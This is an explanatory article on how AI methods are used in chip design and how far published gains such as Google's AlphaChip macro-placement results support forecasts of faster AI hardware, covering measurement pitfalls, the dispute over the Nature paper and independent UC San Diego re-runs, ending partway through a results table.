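# How far published AI chip design gains support forecasts of faster AI hardware

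## How a chip is designed and how a design gain is measured

A computer chip is a small piece of silicon with up to hundreds of billions of transistors, the electrical switches that make up its circuits. That is too many to draw by hand, so engineers write a description of what the chip must do, and electronic design automation (EDA) software, a chain of specialised programs, turns it into a layout that a factory can make. Engineers have also begun to use machine learning in this work over the past several years. Google researchers published a machine learning method for laying out chips in 2021, and in November 2026 OpenAI reported in *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models* that its models had optimised circuits in Jalapeño, the company's first custom chip for running AI models.

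AI models train and run on chips, so better ways of designing chips could lead to better AI, and some forecasts give this feedback loop a large role. The evidence for it is mostly percentage reductions in power or wire on a particular circuit. If researchers report that AI improved a chip design by 10 percent, progress in AI hardware will usually speed up by far less than that, and sometimes the figure supports no conclusion about hardware progress. What a reported gain implies depends on where in the design process it falls and on what the researchers measured.

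### From specification to silicon

*The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) describes chip design as a multi-year sequence of thirteen stages, many of which overlap and loop back to earlier ones. During planning and architecture, which come first, the design team sets targets for speed, power, silicon area and cost, then decides how much memory the chip will hold, how wide its data paths will be and how to divide it into blocks. This work produces block diagrams and an area budget, and can take most of a year. Levytam (2026), in *Former Apple Chip Architect Says AI Cuts Months From Early CPU Design*, quotes a figure of 7 to 12 months for early processor research. The architect, Gerard Williams III, says his company Nuvacore has shortened this to 2 to 3 months. Nuvacore's first processor is still in development.

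Engineers then write the hardware description code, called register-transfer level (RTL) code, which specifies how data moves between the chip's storage elements on every tick of its clock. In most large chips only about 20 to 30 percent of this code is custom, and the team licenses or reuses the rest. Verification runs alongside the coding. Engineers simulate the design under millions of random inputs, or prove mathematically that some property always holds, until they have tested all the behaviour they planned to. This is the most laborious part of a project. Wong and colleagues put it at up to 70 percent of total effort, while Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), a survey of 604 participants, found that it takes roughly half of project time. Once verification is complete, the team freezes the code.

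Logic synthesis software translates the frozen code into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them, and picks each gate from the factory's catalogue of ready-made "standard cells". Physical design then turns the netlist into a layout, starting with floorplanning, in which engineers fix the chip's outline and reserve regions for its parts. Floorplanning includes macro placement, which positions the large blocks, mostly memories. Software then positions millions of standard cells (placement), builds the network that carries the clock signal, and draws the wires across 10 to 19 layers of metal (routing).

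Any one of these steps can be quick. In *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2023), human experts took under 12 hours to place the macros of each of several test designs, and a commercial tool took under two. But the steps constrain each other. *OpenLayout* (2026) explains that the floorplan limits what placement can achieve, and that placement determines how much crowding and timing margin remain for routing. Engineers therefore repeat placement and routing many times. According to *VeriLoC* (2025), one pass through the full set of tools takes months, even for a large team.

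Sign-off is the last round of checks, in which the team confirms that every signal arrives on time and that the layout matches the netlist and obeys the factory's geometric rules, which can fill more than 1,000 pages. The team then sends the finished layout file to the factory, a step called tape-out. First samples typically come back 8 to 12 weeks later, though Wong and colleagues also give three to four months for wafer manufacture in general. The samples rarely go straight into production. In 2026, 5 percent of Siemens EDA's respondents on custom chip projects reported success with first silicon, down from 14.4 percent in 2024. A failed attempt adds months, and at advanced factories a new set of masks, the stencils used to print the circuit, costs tens of millions of dollars.

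### What the percentages measure

Designers judge a layout by its power, performance and area (PPA): how much energy it uses, how fast it runs and how much silicon it covers. They often report performance as slack, the margin by which a signal meets its deadline. Total negative slack adds up the shortfalls of the signals that miss their deadlines, so a value closer to zero is better. In tests by Cheng and colleagues, one layout of Ariane, a small open-source processor core, had a power of 505 milliwatts, an area of 16,570 square micrometres and a total negative slack of −184 nanoseconds. Larger gates switch faster but draw more power, so designers can improve one measure by worsening another. A claim of "10 percent better PPA" is therefore ambiguous without all three figures.

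Four weaknesses recur in published claims of such gains: proxy metrics, run-to-run noise, weak baselines and undisclosed designs.

The most reliable figures short of a working chip are post-route results, which the design tool computes after it has placed every cell and drawn every wire. That takes too long for a search method that must compare thousands of candidate layouts, so such methods steer by a proxy cost, a quick score that stands in for the finished design. Google's version is

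proxy cost = wire length + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion

where each term is a normalised score and lower is better. For one Ariane layout the sum is 0.102 + 0.259 + 0.487 = 0.848. Neither power nor timing appears in it, and the omission matters. On BlackParrot, a larger open-source processor, Cheng and colleagues compared six ways of placing the macros. The layout with the best proxy cost (0.878) had the worst total negative slack after routing, −3,013 nanoseconds. The human expert's layout had the worst proxy cost (1.263) and the best slack, −322 nanoseconds.

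Because one reversal could be chance, the same researchers also compared how the proxy and the post-route results ranked 30 Ariane layouts with good proxy costs. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, the agreement was 0.40 for wire length, 0.32 for power and 0.09 for total negative slack. In that range, the proxy cost is almost no use for predicting timing.

Run-to-run noise is the spread in results when someone repeats a method with another random seed (the number used to start its random number generator) or with a trivial change of input. Cheng and colleagues ran Google's method nine times on the same Ariane design, three times with each of three seeds. Total negative slack ranged from −60 to −355 nanoseconds, and three runs with the same seed gave −164, −228 and −355. Power varied by less than 1 percent across all nine runs. So on this design a 3 percent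 power saving would be well above the noise, while a halving of total negative slack in a single run could be luck. Some conventional tools always return the same layout for the same input, but changing the target clock period by one picosecond, about a thousandth of the target for Ariane, is enough to produce a different layout.

A baseline is the existing method, tool or human design against which researchers compare a new one. A common choice is simulated annealing, a classical search that makes random changes and accepts fewer bad ones as it proceeds. Some versions are stronger than others. Cheng and colleagues improved theirs by running 80 searches in parallel and periodically replacing the poor ones with copies of the best. The improved version's proxy cost was up to 26 percent lower than the earlier version's, with a quarter of the processor threads. On the design with the 26 percent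 reduction, a new method that had beaten the earlier version by 15 percent would lose to the improved one.

Outsiders can check for these problems only if they have the design, and chip companies seldom release one. This is partly because factories share their process design kits, the files that describe what a manufacturing process can do, only under non-disclosure agreements. Even Cheng and colleagues, who published their scripts and test designs, had to hide absolute figures for a commercial 12-nanometre process. They gave power as a ratio to another result and timing as a ratio to an unspecified clock period. Google's 2021 work remains harder to check because neither its data nor its code was fully available as of November 2025, according to the latest version of Cheng and colleagues' paper.

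### From one tool to faster AI progress

Even a gain that passes all these tests supports a forecast of faster AI progress only if it carries over from one tool step to a finished block, then to the whole chip, and then to the system, meaning the server with its memory and networking. It must then improve price-performance, the computing operations per second that a dollar of hardware buys, and finally speed up AI progress itself.

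At each step from block to chip to system, a gain in one part improves the whole only in proportion to that part's share of it. If a block takes up a share *s* of a chip's area and a new method shrinks the block by a fraction *g*, the chip shrinks by *s* × *g*. In an invented but plausible example, AI shrinks a block by 10 percent, the block covers 20 percent of the chip, and the chip's silicon makes up a third of the system's price. The chip then shrinks by 2 percent and, if the cost of silicon is proportional to its area, the system gets about 0.7 percent cheaper.

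Running time follows the same logic, which computer architects know as Amdahl's law. If a part accounts for a share *s* of the time a task takes, and someone makes that part *k* times as fast, the whole task speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

If a part takes 30 percent of the total time, doubling its speed makes the whole 1.18 times as fast. Making it infinitely fast would make the whole only 1.43 times as fast.

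A circuit's share of a chip's area can be a poor guide to how much a better circuit would improve the chip's speed or energy use. A chip's clock can run no faster than its slowest signal path allows, so a faster adder doesn't speed up the clock if the slowest path is elsewhere. If the adder is on the slowest path, even a small fix speeds up the whole chip until another path becomes the slowest. Chen, Cong and colleagues (2026) write in *AI+HW 2035* that moving data now uses more energy than computing with it. Where that holds, halving the energy of every arithmetic circuit would save less than a quarter of the energy used for computing and data movement combined.

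News coverage often skips these steps. *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA* (Ferreira, 2026) attributes the gain to the whole graphics processor. If the gain applies only to circuit blocks that make up, say, a quarter of the processor, the processor as a whole gains 3.5 percent.

The last link, from price-performance to AI progress, can fail even when the chip is clearly better. OpenAI did not design Jalapeño to train new models, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026), so the company still depends on Nvidia and others for that work. Cheaper computing for users may still help indirectly, by bringing in revenue or freeing other chips for research. Computing power is also only one of several inputs to AI research, so the share rule applies here as well.

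### A better chip, or the same chip sooner

The gains discussed so far make the finished chip better. AI may also help deliver the same chip sooner or with fewer engineers, which would not change its PPA.

The Jalapeño chip shows how hard it is to measure AI's contribution to a design. OpenAI said in August 2026 that earlier generations of its models had helped the team design the chip and bring it into operation. Tom's Hardware reported that it reached tape-out in nine months, very fast for a custom chip, but said the extent of AI's role was unclear. Jon Peddie Research counted roughly 16 months to the same milestone, so the two counts must start at different points. SemiAnalysis agreed that AI had sped up the work but also credited heavy spending, pragmatic design choices and a strong team. Isolating AI's contribution would require knowing how long the same people would have taken without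 the models.

The share rule also applies to schedules. If verification takes half of a project's time and AI halves it, the project shortens by a quarter at most. AI does not yet reach all of that work. In Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026), 82.8 percent of participants reported using AI in verification beyond pilot projects, but only 9.0 percent called it broadly integrated across the verification flow. Faster design tools also do not shorten manufacturing. TechRadar's *OpenAI lifts the lid on its in-house Jalapeño chip* reported that volume production would not ramp up until 2027, even though OpenAI presented measured results in August 2026.

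Growing chip complexity will absorb some of the saved effort. Wong and colleagues estimate that complexity grows by about 50 percent a year and design productivity by about 20 percent. Dividing 1.5 by 1.2 gives 1.25, so each year's chips need about a quarter more engineering effort than the last year's. A tool that raised productivity by a further 25 percent in one year would only keep effort level that year, without shortening the design schedule.

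Beyond that point, faster design could matter a great deal because the gains compound. If each generation of chips doubles performance, releasing one every 24 months raises performance 41 percent a year, and releasing one every 18 months raises it 59 percent. This assumes that every generation still doubles performance, but part of the improvement comes from new manufacturing processes, which depend on the factory's schedule. Intel had given customers an early design kit for its 18A process by September 2022 and launched its own processors on 18A in January 2026. A design team that finished a year early would have had to wait for the factory or use the older process.

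## Google's claim that AI lays out chips better than engineers

In June 2021 Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google published "A graph placement methodology for fast chip design" in *Nature*. They reported that a machine learning system could place a block's macros in under six hours, and that the layouts matched or beat those of human experts. Google named the system AlphaChip in 2024 and says it has used AlphaChip layouts in several generations of the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), its chip for training and running AI models. That makes AlphaChip an early working example of AI helping to design the hardware that AI runs on, but the results are heavily disputed. Some Google researchers questioned them before the paper went to the journal, and outsiders cannot repeat the main tests because the designs are secret.

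### How the agent places macros

AlphaChip uses reinforcement learning, in which a program (the "agent") tries actions, receives a score and adjusts itself to score higher. In *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* (2024), Google DeepMind likens the task to a board game. The agent starts with an empty grid and places one macro at a time until all are placed.

A block can contain millions of standard cells, too many to reposition in every attempt, so software first groups them into clusters. The agent then picks a grid square for each macro, using a neural network that represents the block as a graph, with components as points and connections as lines. After the last macro, a simple method places the clusters by treating wires as springs and finding where their forces balance. The agent then receives its reward, which is the negative of the proxy cost. The reward is higher when estimated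 wires are shorter, density is lower (parts are less tightly crowded) and congestion is lower (fewer wires compete for the same space). Because the reward comes only at the end, the agent needs many attempts to learn which early choices were bad.

No wires exist at this point, so the program has to estimate their length. For each set of pins that must connect, it takes half the perimeter of the smallest rectangle that contains them:

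length = (max *x* − min *x*) + (max *y* − min *y*)

The estimated wire length of a connection is the width plus the height of the smallest rectangle that contains its pins, so three pins at (0, 0), (3, 1) and (2, 5) give 3 + 5 = 8. The sum of these estimates over all connections tracks the final wire length reasonably well. After the agent places the macros, a commercial tool places the standard cells.

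Unlike a conventional search, the agent can improve with practice. Before its main tests, the Google team trained it for 48 hours on 20 other TPU blocks, a step called pre-training, and then let it refine its layout of each new block. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) cites an experiment on the open-source Ariane core, where an agent without pre-training took 48 hours to approach what a pre-trained one produced in 6. The team also used a lot of hardware: 16 graphics processors and 512 "experience collectors", which generate trial layouts for the agent to learn from.

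### What the Nature paper measured

The six hours cover only the agent's work on a new block. Pre-training adds nearly 10 hours per block when spread over the five blocks in the paper's main table, but would add only about 2 if spread over 25. In a 2022 flow diagram of the whole process, the critic Groeneveld allowed another 4 to 8 hours for the commercial tool that finishes the layout. He also questioned the claim that engineers need six weeks to place the macros by hand. The Google team said the time fell from days or weeks to hours but gave no breakdown by block, so readers cannot tell how much of the engineers' time went on waiting or on changes to the design itself. The experts who worked with Cheng and colleagues needed only hours, but they worked on public designs rather than TPU blocks.

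The table below shows most columns of the main table, which compares the agent with human engineers on five TPU blocks. Each cell gives the engineers' result first, then the agent's. "Worst miss" is the largest amount by which any signal missed its deadline. The table gives both timing measures as positive amounts, so lower is better in every column.

| Block | Worst miss (picoseconds) | Total negative slack (nanoseconds) | Power (watts) | Wire length (metres) |
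| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 136 / 84 | 47.6 / 23.3 | 3.74 / 3.59 | 51.12 / 51.29 |
| 2 | 75 / 59 | 98.1 / 170.0 | 3.56 / 3.13 | 62.92 / 59.11 |
| 3 | 18 / 11 | 0.2 / 2.2 | 1.42 / 1.38 | 20.74 / 20.80 |
| 4 | 58 / 52 | 17.9 / 0.7 | 2.17 / 2.21 | 29.16 / 28.50 |
| 5 | 107 / 68 | 97.2 / 141.0 | 3.23 / 3.28 | 37.99 / 36.59 |

A commercial tool produced these figures after placing the standard cells around the fixed macros and planning the wire routes, so they are much better evidence than a proxy cost. But every layout in the table still had signals that missed their deadlines, a problem engineers must fix before tape-out. The blocks were therefore only partway through physical design, and later fixes could have widened or narrowed the gaps.

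The agent's worst timing miss was 10 to 39 percent smaller than the engineers' on all five blocks. Its total negative slack was better on two blocks and worse on three. It saved power on three blocks and used slightly more on two. The average power saving was 3.1 percent, or 0.9 percent without block 2. Its wires were 2.3 percent shorter on average. The team reported no significance test. Judging by the run-to-run noise that Cheng and colleagues measured on Ariane, single runs are weak evidence about total negative slack, but the power savings and increases are probably real if TPU blocks behave like Ariane.

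The other baseline in the table is RePlAce, an academic placement program from the University of California, San Diego. Its layouts had a larger worst timing miss than the agent's on every block, but shorter wires on three of the five, by 13 percent on block 5. Critics argue that the Google team misused RePlAce by giving it clustered cells, though its developers built it to handle millions of separate ones. Goldie and colleagues reply that they corresponded at length with Andrew Kahng, a senior RePlAce developer, to get the settings right. The team also compared the agent with simulated annealing, but did not report timing or power for that comparison.

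Commercial tools are missing from the table because their licences forbid published comparisons. Goldie and colleagues instead describe a blind test from May 2020 on 20 TPU blocks. The engineer responsible for each block ranked anonymous layouts on their final quality measures, and a panel of seven experts then reviewed the rankings. The agent beat one leading commercial tool 13 to 4, with 3 ties, and another 15 to 1, with 4 ties. If the agent and the first tool were equally good, the agent would win 13 or more of 17 decided contests only about 2.5 percent of the time, and the equivalent chance for the second tool is far smaller. This is the best evidence Google has offered that its method beat the commercial software of the time, but the win counts don't show how large the margins were, and the data remain private. Satrajit Chatterjee, a former Google engineering manager who later sued the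 company, alleged that Google had obtained better results with commercial tools before it submitted the paper.

Outsiders cannot settle such disagreements because Google has not released the TPU blocks. In *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024), Igor Markov, a specialist in chip placement, lists other information that Google left out: the number, size and shape of the macros in each block, how full the blocks were, and who the human designers were and how hard they tried. He also points out that the five blocks were a small sample of those Google had and came from a TPU generation already in production.

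Google says in its defence that modern chip designs are commercially sensitive and that no open designs exist for the most advanced manufacturing processes. Patrick Madden, a computer scientist at Binghamton University, told Communications of the ACM (2023), the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, that every company has secrets, which is why the field uses public benchmarks. The Google team did run its method on Ariane and, in a follow-up paper, on a public contest benchmark, but critics say the contest designs have only a handful of macros each. While reporting *Updates Spark Uproar* (2024), the magazine asked Google for benchmark results and did not get them. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, told it that "people cannot say the claims are wrong", but that Google could have chosen to publish the evidence.

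### A dissent inside Google

Chatterjee's job at Google included evaluating the chip design project. He and several colleagues wrote a rival study, "Stronger Baselines for Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning in Chip Placement", which later leaked. With access to Google's code, they tested 20 TPU blocks and 17 public circuits that IBM had contributed to a 2004 benchmark. They gave simulated annealing more types of moves and a better starting layout, then ran it with the same computing resources as the agent. Annealing usually scored better on the agent's own proxy cost, and in less time.

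RePlAce, run without clustering, also did well on the public circuits. On one of them, the agent's estimated wire length was 44.1, 60 percent more than RePlAce's 27.5. Much of the difference seems to come from the grid, which forces small macros apart and lengthens the wires between them.

In February 2022 an internal committee refused to let the group publish its draft. Goldie and colleagues say that the committee found that the experiments did not support the conclusions, and that another Google team had independently reproduced the original results. They also say they gave the committee short scripts that produced much better results for the agent than the draft reported, good enough to beat the draft's improved annealing, but they do not give the numbers. The draft is important because the group had access that outside critics lacked, but no journal has reviewed it and the two groups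 disagree about what the same code produces.

Google fired Chatterjee in March 2022. *Verified First Amended Complaint for Damages and Demand for Jury Trial* (Chatterjee, 2023) accused the company of wrongful termination and of breaking California's whistleblower law. Chatterjee alleged that flaws in the project's methods had favoured the agent, that a fair comparison gave mixed results, and that subordinates of Jeff Dean, the *Nature* paper's senior author, had chaired the committee. *Fired Google AI Engineer's Whistleblower Lawsuit Moves Ahead* (Bloomberg, 2023) reported a judge's tentative ruling that his claims could proceed. The ruling concerned whether he had a case to argue, and the two sides settled in May 2024, before trial. Goldie and colleagues quote a sworn statement filed in the case, according to which Chatterjee told a Google investigator that he suspected fraud but had no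 evidence of it.

### Nature's investigation

On 20 September 2023, *Nature* added a note to the paper warning that critics had questioned its performance claims and that the editors were investigating. The next day it retracted the 2021 commentary introducing the paper. Kahng, who wrote the commentary after peer-reviewing the paper, had called the results seemingly "magical". By 2023 he and colleagues at UC San Diego had run their own version of Google's method and found that it did not beat existing approaches in most cases. According to the retraction notice, new information about Google's methods had changed his assessment.

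The investigation ended in the Google team's favour. Goldie and colleagues quote an April 2024 message from Karl Ziemelis, *Nature*'s chief physical sciences editor, saying there was "little that actually needs correcting". In September 2024 the journal removed its warning without a public explanation and published an addendum by the original team, which introduced the name AlphaChip and filled in details that critics had found missing. Google also released a version of the agent pre-trained on 20 TPU blocks, although The Decoder's *Google DeepMind opens up AlphaChip* reported that the company advised users to train on their own blocks. Google did not release the 20 blocks, so outsiders cannot rule out that the agent was trained on a circuit similar to one they test it on.

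One of the missing details was that the software used positions from a commercial tool when it grouped the standard cells. If AlphaChip depends on those positions, part of its performance may come from that tool. Goldie and colleagues say the agent never sees them. In their test on one block of a later TPU, leaving the positions out made wire length 0.8 percent shorter and total negative slack about 5 percent worse. A reader commenting on the 2024 magazine article objected that this block had 4 to 12 times less wire than the blocks in the original paper and was only about 24 percent full, so a poor layout would have been hard to find. Cheng and colleagues found that results depended significantly on the starting positions, but their test piled every component onto a single point, which Goldie and colleagues call contrived. Neither test is strong enough to show how much the commercial tool's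 positions matter for a typical block.

### Markov's critique and the reply

Markov posted his critique, *The False Dawn*, as a preprint in 2023, and *Communications of the ACM* published a revised version in late 2024. He compared the Google team's paper with the leaked study and the work at UC San Diego, and argued that both sets of experiments show human designers, simulated annealing or commercial software outperforming Google's method. He gave three reasons to expect this result. Annealing can swap and shift macros after placing them, while the agent has to start a new attempt. The grid limits where macros can go. The proxy cost doesn't include timing, so the agent cannot optimize for the timing improvements that the paper reported.

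Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean replied that the UC San Diego researchers had not run the method published in *Nature*. They said the researchers had skipped pre-training, used 26 experience collectors instead of 512 and 8 graphics processors instead of 16, and stopped training before the agent had finished improving. They compared testing the agent without pre-training to testing a Go program that had never seen a game of Go. They also complained that the researchers had refused or been unable to share the processed circuits behind their main results, despite more than ten requests. Each side says the other has withheld the designs needed to check its work.

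The lack of pre-training is a serious objection to the 2023 experiments. Markov answers that Google's published instructions said it was unnecessary for reproducing the results, and that the company had not released the training blocks. He says the leaked study did test pre-training, using Google's internal code, and found that it made no difference to the comparisons with annealing and RePlAce. He also cites a 2022 follow-up by Google engineers, in which pre-training on varied TPU blocks saved time but did not improve the layouts, and quality rose only when the agent had trained on earlier versions of the same design. Goldie and colleagues point to a chart in the original paper that shows quality rising with the number of training blocks. Cheng and colleagues have since repeated their tests with pre-training and more computing power, which gives more direct evidence than either side's reading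 of older charts.

They also disagree about tests on older manufacturing processes. UC San Diego's circuits used 45- and 12-nanometre processes, while the TPU blocks used processes below 7 nanometres. Markov argues that wire length comparisons carry over, because shrinking a layout shrinks every estimated length by the same factor and leaves the ranking unchanged. That is true of wire length, but Goldie and colleagues are right that congestion does not scale so simply. Below about 10 nanometres, factories usually print a layer in several passes, and routing gets crowded at lower densities. The agent might need different reward weights on older processes, and UC San Diego did not adjust them. This objection cannot explain the gap between 44.1 and 27.5 in the leaked study, because those figures compare only wire length.

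### What each side stood to gain

Most of the people in this dispute had a professional or financial interest in the outcome. Dean is chief scientist at Google, which sells access to TPUs. Goldie and Mirhoseini later founded Ricursive, a chip design company that builds on the ideas behind AlphaChip. Chatterjee was suing Google. Kahng helped develop RePlAce, one of the baselines.

Markov works for Synopsys, which sells commercial chip design software. Goldie and colleagues say that his article in *Communications of the ACM* did not disclose that job or that he co-wrote the leaked study, which the article treats as a separate evaluation. His preprint does state the Synopsys job, and notes that Kahng supervised his doctorate in the 1990s. In December 2024 the magazine's editor-in-chief, James Larus, invited Dean and his co-authors to submit their technical response for peer review. As of 2026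 the published article carries an "expression of concern", in which the ACM says it is investigating the article's content and the transparency of its disclosures.

Markov's argument that separate groups reached the same conclusion is weakened by his interests, since he belonged to one of the groups and had a long-standing tie to the leader of another. His interests do not affect the measurements he cites, which other people can examine. Google's statement that its results have been independently reproduced calls for the same caution, because the team that reproduced them also worked at Google.

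### Does use in real chips settle it?

Google has cited production use since the day the paper appeared, when Goldie and Mirhoseini added a note to *Chip Design with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) that the improved method had helped design the next TPUs. Goldie and colleagues later reported that Google taped out 10 AlphaChip layouts in the TPU v5e in August 2020, 15 in the v5p in September 2021 and 25 in the Trillium chip in October 2022. Google adopted 7 more in Axion, its general-purpose data centre processor. The Taiwanese chip company MediaTek has also said it extended the method for its most advanced chips.

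Google had strong reasons not to put bad layouts in these products. Goldie and colleagues say it took a long time to win the TPU engineers' trust, even after the agent was outperforming human experts on the metrics. Markov suggests that Google may have been "dogfooding", or using its own technology even where it was inferior, on blocks that do not limit the chip's speed. He offers no direct evidence for this, and it becomes harder to believe as the number of blocks grows. Google's adoption of AlphaChip is good evidence that it produces layouts that experienced engineers will accept and that work in silicon.

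Google DeepMind reports that AlphaChip's layouts had shorter wires on average than those of its TPU design team, by a margin that grew with each generation, but this is weak evidence that AlphaChip beats the alternatives. The comparison covers one team and one measure, and leaves out simulated annealing and commercial tools. There may also be a selection effect. Suppose the agent and the engineers are equally good on average, and the team ships the better layout for each block. The agent would then have the better layout for about half the blocks. If Google's averages cover only the blocks that shipped with AlphaChip layouts, they would show a gain even though the agent was no better overall. The team would still benefit from having a second layout to choose from, but another program could also provide one.

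Google's experience and the critics' results could both be accurate. Google pre-trains the agent on blocks from earlier TPUs, and a new TPU may contain revised versions of those blocks. In its 2022 follow-up, Google found that pre-training improved quality in this situation. An outsider who tests the agent on an unfamiliar circuit does not get this benefit. If this explanation is right, AlphaChip is useful to a company that redesigns similar chips every year or two, but its results are weaker evidence about chip design in general. Software vendors have not adopted it as Google has. In April 2026 Thomas Andersen, a vice president at Synopsys, said that reinforcement learning in the core algorithms of design software "hasn't really panned out", though his company sells competing tools.

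Google has not published how much of each TPU's area or power AlphaChip's blocks account for, so nobody outside the company can calculate the method's effect on the whole chip.

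## The independent re-runs of Google's method

Outside researchers can run AlphaChip on public circuits but not on Google's TPU blocks. Researchers at the University of California, San Diego, including Chung-Kuan Cheng and Andrew Kahng, have done so twice. On most of their circuits, conventional methods produced better layouts than AlphaChip with far less computing, though AlphaChip did better on timing than one of those methods, simulated annealing. The experiments also showed that a good proxy cost or a single run tells designers little about the finished layout.

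### The 2023 study

Google released code for its method in January 2022, but the part that calculates the proxy cost and the part that positions the clusters of standard cells came only as compiled programs, which outsiders can run but not read. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, worked out what both parts do and published open versions. They also found that the agent's map of the circuit records only direct connections, whereas the map described in the *Nature* paper also takes account of how many storage elements lie between two components, which matters for timing. Since the proxy cost leaves out timing too, the released agent has no direct information about it.

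The researchers tested three open-source designs. Ariane has 133 macros, all the same size, and about 100,000 standard cells. BlackParrot, a four-core processor, has 220 macros of several sizes and roughly 700,000 to 800,000 cells. MemPool Group, part of a many-core processor, has 324 macros and more than 2.5 million cells. The team laid out each design in a 45-nanometre research process and in GlobalFoundries' commercial 12-nanometre process, for six test cases.

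Annealing reached a better proxy cost than AlphaChip in four of the six cases and used less wire in five, while AlphaChip had the better total negative slack in four. Human experts beat AlphaChip on the two larger designs. Cadence's commercial placer and AutoDMP, a placement program from Nvidia, generally needed the least wire. On BlackParrot at 12 nanometres, AutoDMP needed about 40 percent less than AlphaChip. The researchers also ran the methods on the 17 old IBM circuits from the leaked Google study. RePlAce had the best proxy cost and annealing the second best on all 17, and AlphaChip came last.

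To check its setup, the team had Google engineers train the agent on one of the Ariane circuits inside Google, and the two groups got similar training curves and finished layouts. Goldie and colleagues reply that this confirmed only that the engineers could train from scratch on one simple case. They say the same engineers had raised concerns before the study came out about its computing power and proxy cost weights.

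### How the update answers Google

Cheng and Kahng's group then redid the experiment to address Google's objections. An IEEE journal accepted the new version in December 2025 after two rounds of peer review, which the 2023 conference paper had not had.

In the update, Cheng and colleagues compared macro placements from seven sources. Three were versions of AlphaChip. The first was trained from scratch on each circuit. The second started from the model Google had pre-trained on 20 TPU blocks, then refined its layout of the new circuit (fine-tuning). The researchers pre-trained the third themselves. The other four sources were simulated annealing, a 2024 version of RePlAce, Cadence's commercial placer, and human experts at IBM Research, ETH Zurich and UC San Diego.

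Every placement then went through the same Cadence software, which discarded any earlier positions for the standard cells, shifted the macros into legal positions and drew the power grid. It then placed the cells, built the clock network, routed the wires and made a last round of fixes. The results were therefore measured after routing, whereas those in Google's 2021 table were measured when the software had only planned the wire routes.

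Google's main objection was partly justified, because pre-training helped a lot on BlackParrot. At 45 nanometres, starting AlphaChip from Google's model instead of training it from scratch cut wire length by 31 percent, from 47.8 to 33.2 metres, and power by 5 percent. On a 532-macro circuit that the team made by joining four copies of Ariane, fine-tuning that model worked, while training from scratch failed. On ordinary Ariane, however, training from scratch reached a good layout about as quickly as fine-tuning did, although Google had reported in 2022 that it took five times as long.

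Even with pre-training, AlphaChip did not match conventional methods. On BlackParrot at 45 nanometres, annealing used 13 percent less wire than the fine-tuned AlphaChip, and the commercial placer used 30 percent less.

Google's in-house practice might work better, since new TPU blocks can resemble the ones the agent has already trained on. The researchers tried to imitate this by pre-training on seven altered copies of Ariane, which they mirrored or whose input and output ports they shifted along the edge. The resulting model reached worse proxy costs on the original Ariane than Google's general model in all three technologies. This is only weak evidence about Google's practice, because mirrored copies are a poor substitute for an earlier version of a block. The team also had trouble pre-training on varied sets, succeeding at 45 nanometres with three or four altered copies of MemPool but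 failing with five or seven.

**Computing power.** The update used 256 experience collectors instead of 26. Google's 2021 team used 512, but according to its 2022 follow-up, extra collectors speed up training without changing the quality of the result. Cheng and colleagues kept 8 graphics processors, citing the same follow-up, which recommended that setup because of the large batch of data it processes at each step. They also trained for 400 rounds, twice the number Google's instructions suggest, and ran the agent up to twice more before declaring a failure.

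The San Diego team's best check used the only 7-nanometre circuit that Google has published, a version of Ariane. Google's reference run had a proxy cost of 0.787. The team got 0.772 from scratch and 0.761 with fine-tuning, so it was probably running the method correctly, at least on a small circuit. This is less clear for larger circuits. On BlackParrot at 45 nanometres, the new from-scratch run used 47.8 metres of wire, while 18 runs in the 2023 study averaged 37.9 metres with less computing power. Changes to Google's code between the two studies or bad luck could explain the difference. Google's own engineers might get better results from the agent on such circuits.

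**Old technology.** The update adds 7-nanometre tests. Google's Ariane files lack the timing and layout data needed for routing, so the team could compare only proxy costs and estimated wire length after cell placement for that circuit. The estimated wire length was 14 percent shorter with annealing than with fine-tuned AlphaChip, and 21 percent shorter with the commercial placer. To get full post-route results, the team moved its three designs to ASAP7, an open 7-nanometre research kit from Arizona State University and Arm, and found the same general pattern.

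ASAP7 is not a production process, however, and its memory blocks are generated stand-ins. The researchers also used the same proxy-cost weights for every technology, although Goldie and colleagues had said the weights probably need adjusting. In the 2023 study, annealing beat AlphaChip on proxy cost under three sets of weights, but only on two old IBM circuits. Google's objection about technology is therefore weaker than it was, but still has some force for the most advanced chips.

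Goldie and colleagues had also complained that the study compared AlphaChip with commercial software released years after it. The San Diego team therefore ran the 2019 and 2020 versions of the Cadence placer on Ariane in ASAP7. Both versions used about 13 percent less wire than AlphaChip did with the model Google released in 2024. AlphaChip had better total negative slack, at −105 nanoseconds compared with −129 and −197.

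In 2023, the team found that AlphaChip's layouts used 7 to 10 percent less wire when the software grouped the standard cells with help from a commercial tool's positions. The team's updated tests, on a different process and with newer code, showed no such benefit. On Ariane at 7 nanometres, the run without those positions did slightly better, which agrees with Google's own test. The claim that AlphaChip owes its performance to the commercial tool now has little support.

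Since 2021, Google has recommended positioning the standard cells with DREAMPlace, a faster academic placement program, instead of the original spring method. Cheng and colleagues left this variant out of their main comparison because they wanted to test the claims of the *Nature* paper. They ran it separately and posted the results online, but their article's reviewers advised them to leave it out of the article. The article therefore evaluates the 2021 method with a newer training recipe, and this version may fall short of what Google uses today.

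### Proxy cost against the finished layout

The table below gives BlackParrot's results at 45 nanometres, in order of proxy cost. Lower is better for the first three measures, and closer to zero is better for total negative slack.

| Source of the macro placement | Proxy cost | Routed wire (metres) | Power (milliwatts) | Total negative slack (nanoseconds) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 | 4,512 | −3,012.8 |
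| AlphaChip, fine-tuned | 0.970 | 33.2 | 4,569 | −1,486.5 |
| Commercial placer | 1.024 | 23.1 | 4,429 | −356.2 |
| AlphaChip, from scratch | 1.057 | 47.8 | 4,822 | −1,203.4 |
| RePlAce | 1.151 | 26.9 | 4,485 | −868.0 |
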